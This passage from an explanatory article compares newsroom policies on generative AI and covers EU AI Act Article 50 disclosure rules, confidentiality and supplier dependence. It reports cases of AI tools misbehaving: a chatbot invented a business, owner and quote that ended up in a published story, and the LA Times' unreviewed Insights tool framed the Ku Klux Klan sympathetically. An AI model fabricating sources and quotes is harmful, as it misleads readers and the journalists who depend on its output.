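The people CJR interviewed disagree about how much a written policy matters. "I doubt anyone ever looks at it," Tav Klitgaard, the chief executive of Zetland, said of his company's policy. He puts more trust in shared habits and regular conversation. But reporters at Wisconsin Watch wanted to know the rules after the Wisconsin State Journal fired a journalist over a story containing an AI-invented business, owner and quote.

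Staff who talk every day may be able to rely on shared habits, but freelancers don't pick those habits up. Coda Story's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) therefore covers contractors and editorial contributors as well as staff.

### The same request under different policies

Newsrooms differ on whether reporters may ask a chatbot for story angles. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which the student newspaper updated in July 2026, allows AI for some information gathering but not for "shaping ideas or writing". The less restrictive *Core principles* of the Oregon broadcaster OPB allow AI to help with research and data analysis, provided that it "does not make editorial decisions". Wired's early policy permitted the use of AI for story ideas outright, although Nieman Lab (2023) reported that the magazine's limited tests had produced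 some false leads and boring suggestions.

| Policy | Suggesting angles | Searching 100,000 emails for leads |
|---|---|---|
| The Stanford Daily | Prohibited | Probably allowed as information gathering |
| OPB | Probably allowed if a journalist chooses | Allowed as research, but the tool decides what reporters read |
| Wired, 2023 | Allowed | Allowed as an experiment |

The second column is easier to apply than the third. A program that ranks emails by likely importance shapes a reporter's ideas, even if she thinks of it as a search engine. Putting 94,000 emails at the bottom of the list is also close to an editorial decision.

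The Associated Press revised its rules on AI in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) says that journalists may use AI for early research and document summaries, and that a journalist must review all AI output. This review requirement applies to the 6,000 flagged emails but not to the other 94,000.

Two other policies conflict. Ars Technica prohibits using AI to generate, extract or summarise material that it then attributes to a named source, according to *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, a summary by a user called zdw. Its reporters also can't describe material as "reviewed" unless they have examined it directly. National Public Radio's guidance, which OpenNews quotes in a guide to newsroom policies, recommends AI for tasks that are "hard to do but easy to verify".

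Extracting exact quotes from a long transcript is such a task, because a reporter can search for each quote in seconds. Ars Technica's rule bars her from using AI for it. The ban is safer where people skip that search, as an Ars Technica reporter did. NPR's test is better in a newsroom where a script checks every quote, because it saves time with little added risk.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

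EU law now requires some disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Its fourth paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, covers organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, they can leave out the disclosure only if both of these conditions hold:

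1. The text has gone through human review or editorial control.
2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a fact-check. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

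The duty falls on the news organisation, not on journalists working under its instructions. Its contact details, or those of the responsible editor, should be easy to find.

In one of the Commission's examples, which is similar to the school-cleaning story, a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The newspaper has to label the summary unless it meets both conditions.

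The paragraph doesn't reach a tool that only suggests an angle. It applies to published text, and the Commission excludes text that circulates only inside an organisation. Other uses work out like this:

| Use | Does this paragraph require a label? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests an angle, and a reporter writes the article | No |
| Software flags emails for a reporter to read | No |
| A reporter pastes AI-written sentences into her article | Yes, unless both conditions hold |
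| A website publishes AI summaries automatically | Yes |
| A chatbot summarises the news for one reader | No, but its provider must normally make clear that it is AI |

The labelling requirement in Article 50 therefore depends on who wrote the text, not who chose the subject. A newspaper could get every angle from a chatbot without having to label the stories. There is a good argument for this, since reporters have never had to disclose where they got an idea, and readers would learn little from a label on every story that began with a search. But it also means Article 50 does not address tools that narrow what the news covers.

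### Could the review be nominal?

Macurova Krizova, who took part in working groups for the EU's code of practice on labelling AI content, doubts that the exceptions will work as intended. She told the Reuters Institute that it is easy to go "one step further and end up with an almost ready final piece". An outlet that barely checks its AI text has a reason to call the check a review, because it then avoids the label, and outsiders cannot tell how long the check took.

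The code doesn't remove this doubt. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards. This saves newsrooms from building a second system for the regulator, but how much it helps depends on how well the existing procedures work.

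A nominal review fails the Commission's definition. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with allowances for smaller companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Even if an editor approves a text without reading it, the second condition means someone can still be held responsible.

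This reply is strong in principle, but an authority has to be able to prove that a review was superficial, and it can't do that with a log of opened pages. A record of the editor's corrections would be better evidence, as would a record of how many deliberately planted errors she caught. Outlets that keep such records could easily defend themselves, so the exception would probably work better if regulators asked for them.

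### Disclosure without review at the Los Angeles Times

In 2025, the Los Angeles Times tried labelling AI text that its editorial staff hadn't checked. On March 3, the newspaper's owner announced Insights, a feature for opinion pieces that he described in *A letter to readers* as a way to see "a wide range of different AI-enabled perspectives" (Soon-Shiong, 2025). Insights estimated where a column fell on the political spectrum, summarised it, and added opposing views with sources. The analysis carried a notice that the editorial staff did not create it.

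The next day, the tool added opposing views to a column by Gustavo Arellano about a 1924 Ku Klux Klan rally in Anaheim, California. One of them, quoted in Associated Press' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), was that local histories sometimes presented the 1920s Klan as "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". The newspaper removed the additions within hours. Reilly, in *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*, writes that Soon-Shiong learned of the episode only later, in a CNN interview, and had not seen the column or the AI text.

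The sentence may have been true. Arellano said that the AI "actually got that right", because people in Orange County had long played down the Klan's racism. It could have belonged in his column as a report of local attitudes, but presenting it as an opposing view made it look like a reason to doubt that the Klan was a hate group. A fact-checker might have approved it, but an editor could have asked whether a column against forgetting the Klan needed a counterargument.

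The newspaper's union objected to the lack of review. Its vice-chair, Matt Hamilton, said editors didn't see the additions before publication, according to Futurism. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he supported separating news from opinion more clearly but doubted that analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do much to build trust. The union also thought the money would be better spent on journalists in the field.

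Soon-Shiong argued that opinion pages with only one side become an echo chamber. He told CNN that the removal showed the system had "checks and balances". He said there was some human oversight, but checking every response in real time was hard at that scale. Matt Lewis, a columnist and self-described Reagan Republican, agreed that the feature was useful. He found the counterpoints to his work "very fair", though Insights had labelled his latest column "center-left".

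The aim of showing readers other views is reasonable. The argument about scale is weaker, since a newspaper publishes far fewer columns than a chatbot gives answers, and a column doesn't have to appear within seconds. An editor could have read the opposing views along with the column before publication. Taking them down afterwards can't help people who have already read them.

The label correctly identified the text as produced by AI and not by the editorial staff. A similar label might well satisfy Article 50 today if it were clear enough. But the original label did not identify who was responsible for the text, and the newspaper still had to answer for it when the backlash came.

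A month later, the managing editor said the newspaper had "moved on" from a planned bias meter, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. But Insights was still running. The Associated Press asked how readers were responding and got no reply, so it's unclear whether the feature made them trust the newspaper more or less.

### What to disclose about research

The Associated Press disclosed how it had searched more than 100 podcasts featuring Kash Patel, Donald Trump's choice to lead the FBI, though no law required it to. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* reports that the story ended with a credit for Ernest Kung, the product manager who developed the search tool.

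Wired's advice column *Generative AI Is My Research and Writing Partner. Should I Disclose It?* distinguishes research from composition and treats AI that only points a writer to other sources as less of a problem. That distinction is useful, but some research needs disclosure too. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's count of sanctioned doctors depended on a classifier that could have missed cases, so readers need to know about the classifier to judge the total. If a chatbot suggests an affordability angle and a reporter then establishes the facts herself, telling readers about the chatbot adds almost nothing.

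Martin Schori, formerly of Aftonbladet, told CJR that most readers don't care which tools an outlet uses. He thinks they want to know whether a journalist decides what to report and who is responsible. Cynthia Tu of Sahan Journal, a nonprofit newsroom in Minnesota, has found that readers react worse when an outlet mentions using AI without explaining how and why. These are impressions from two newsrooms, but they suggest that a specific disclosure, such as "Software sorted the emails, and reporters read every one we cite", is better than a general "made with AI" label.

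### Confidential documents

Suppose a cleaner leaks the school's shift logs, and a reporter uploads them to a chatbot to look for gaps. The company that runs the chatbot now has a copy, which it may keep or use to train models, depending on its terms. A court could also order the company to hand over the file. Deleting the cleaner's name may not protect her if only three people worked that shift.

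Many policies prohibit journalists from entering private or confidential information into AI tools. In its *AI Policy*, the small outlet FāVS News promises not to put "private or sensitive information into AI tools". The Associated Press had already urged its journalists in 2023 not to enter confidential information, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*.

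An essay published by Poynter (2023) points out that the risk of sharing secrets with a chatbot isn't unique to AI, since the writer wouldn't put them in a Google Doc either. This suggests having one rule for all outside services instead of a special one for chatbots, though chatbots are no safer as a result.

The Wall Street Journal tells staff to use enterprise-grade tools, which are business versions that usually have stricter terms on data storage and training. A contract lets the newspaper sue the vendor for breaking those terms, but it doesn't prevent a leak. Running a model on the newsroom's own computer keeps the file in-house, though the model may make more errors. That risk is probably worth accepting for the leaked logs, which a reporter could also read herself, but there is no reason to accept it for council minutes that are already public.

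### Depending on suppliers

A newsroom that builds its own tool can still end up depending on an outside company. Klitgaard told CJR that Zetland sold Good Tape, the transcription service it had built, in 2025 but still uses it. The protection of Zetland's recordings now depends on what the new owner has agreed to.

Other organisations try to keep some control through their choice of partners. Factchequeado chose the technology arm of its Spanish partner Maldita to build its chatbot, partly because European data protection standards would then apply. The Danish publisher JP/Politikens began working with four universities in 2019, in part to rely less on the big technology platforms. Such a collaboration takes years and outside funding, which few local newspapers have.

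Der Spiegel depends on outside AI companies in one way that it can't fix by buying different tools. Its director of AI, Ole Reissmann, told the Reuters Institute that outside AI systems take its journalism apart and reassemble it into answers that carry the magazine's name. The magazine can't review or correct these answers. It is working with companies including Google on how their products attribute and present its reporting.

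A newsroom can at least switch off its own tools, an option Reuters insists on. How useful that is depends on whether its staff can still do the work themselves. If a supplier changes its model the week before an election and the summaries get worse, an editor can stop using them only if someone still knows how to cover a council meeting without them and has the time to do it.
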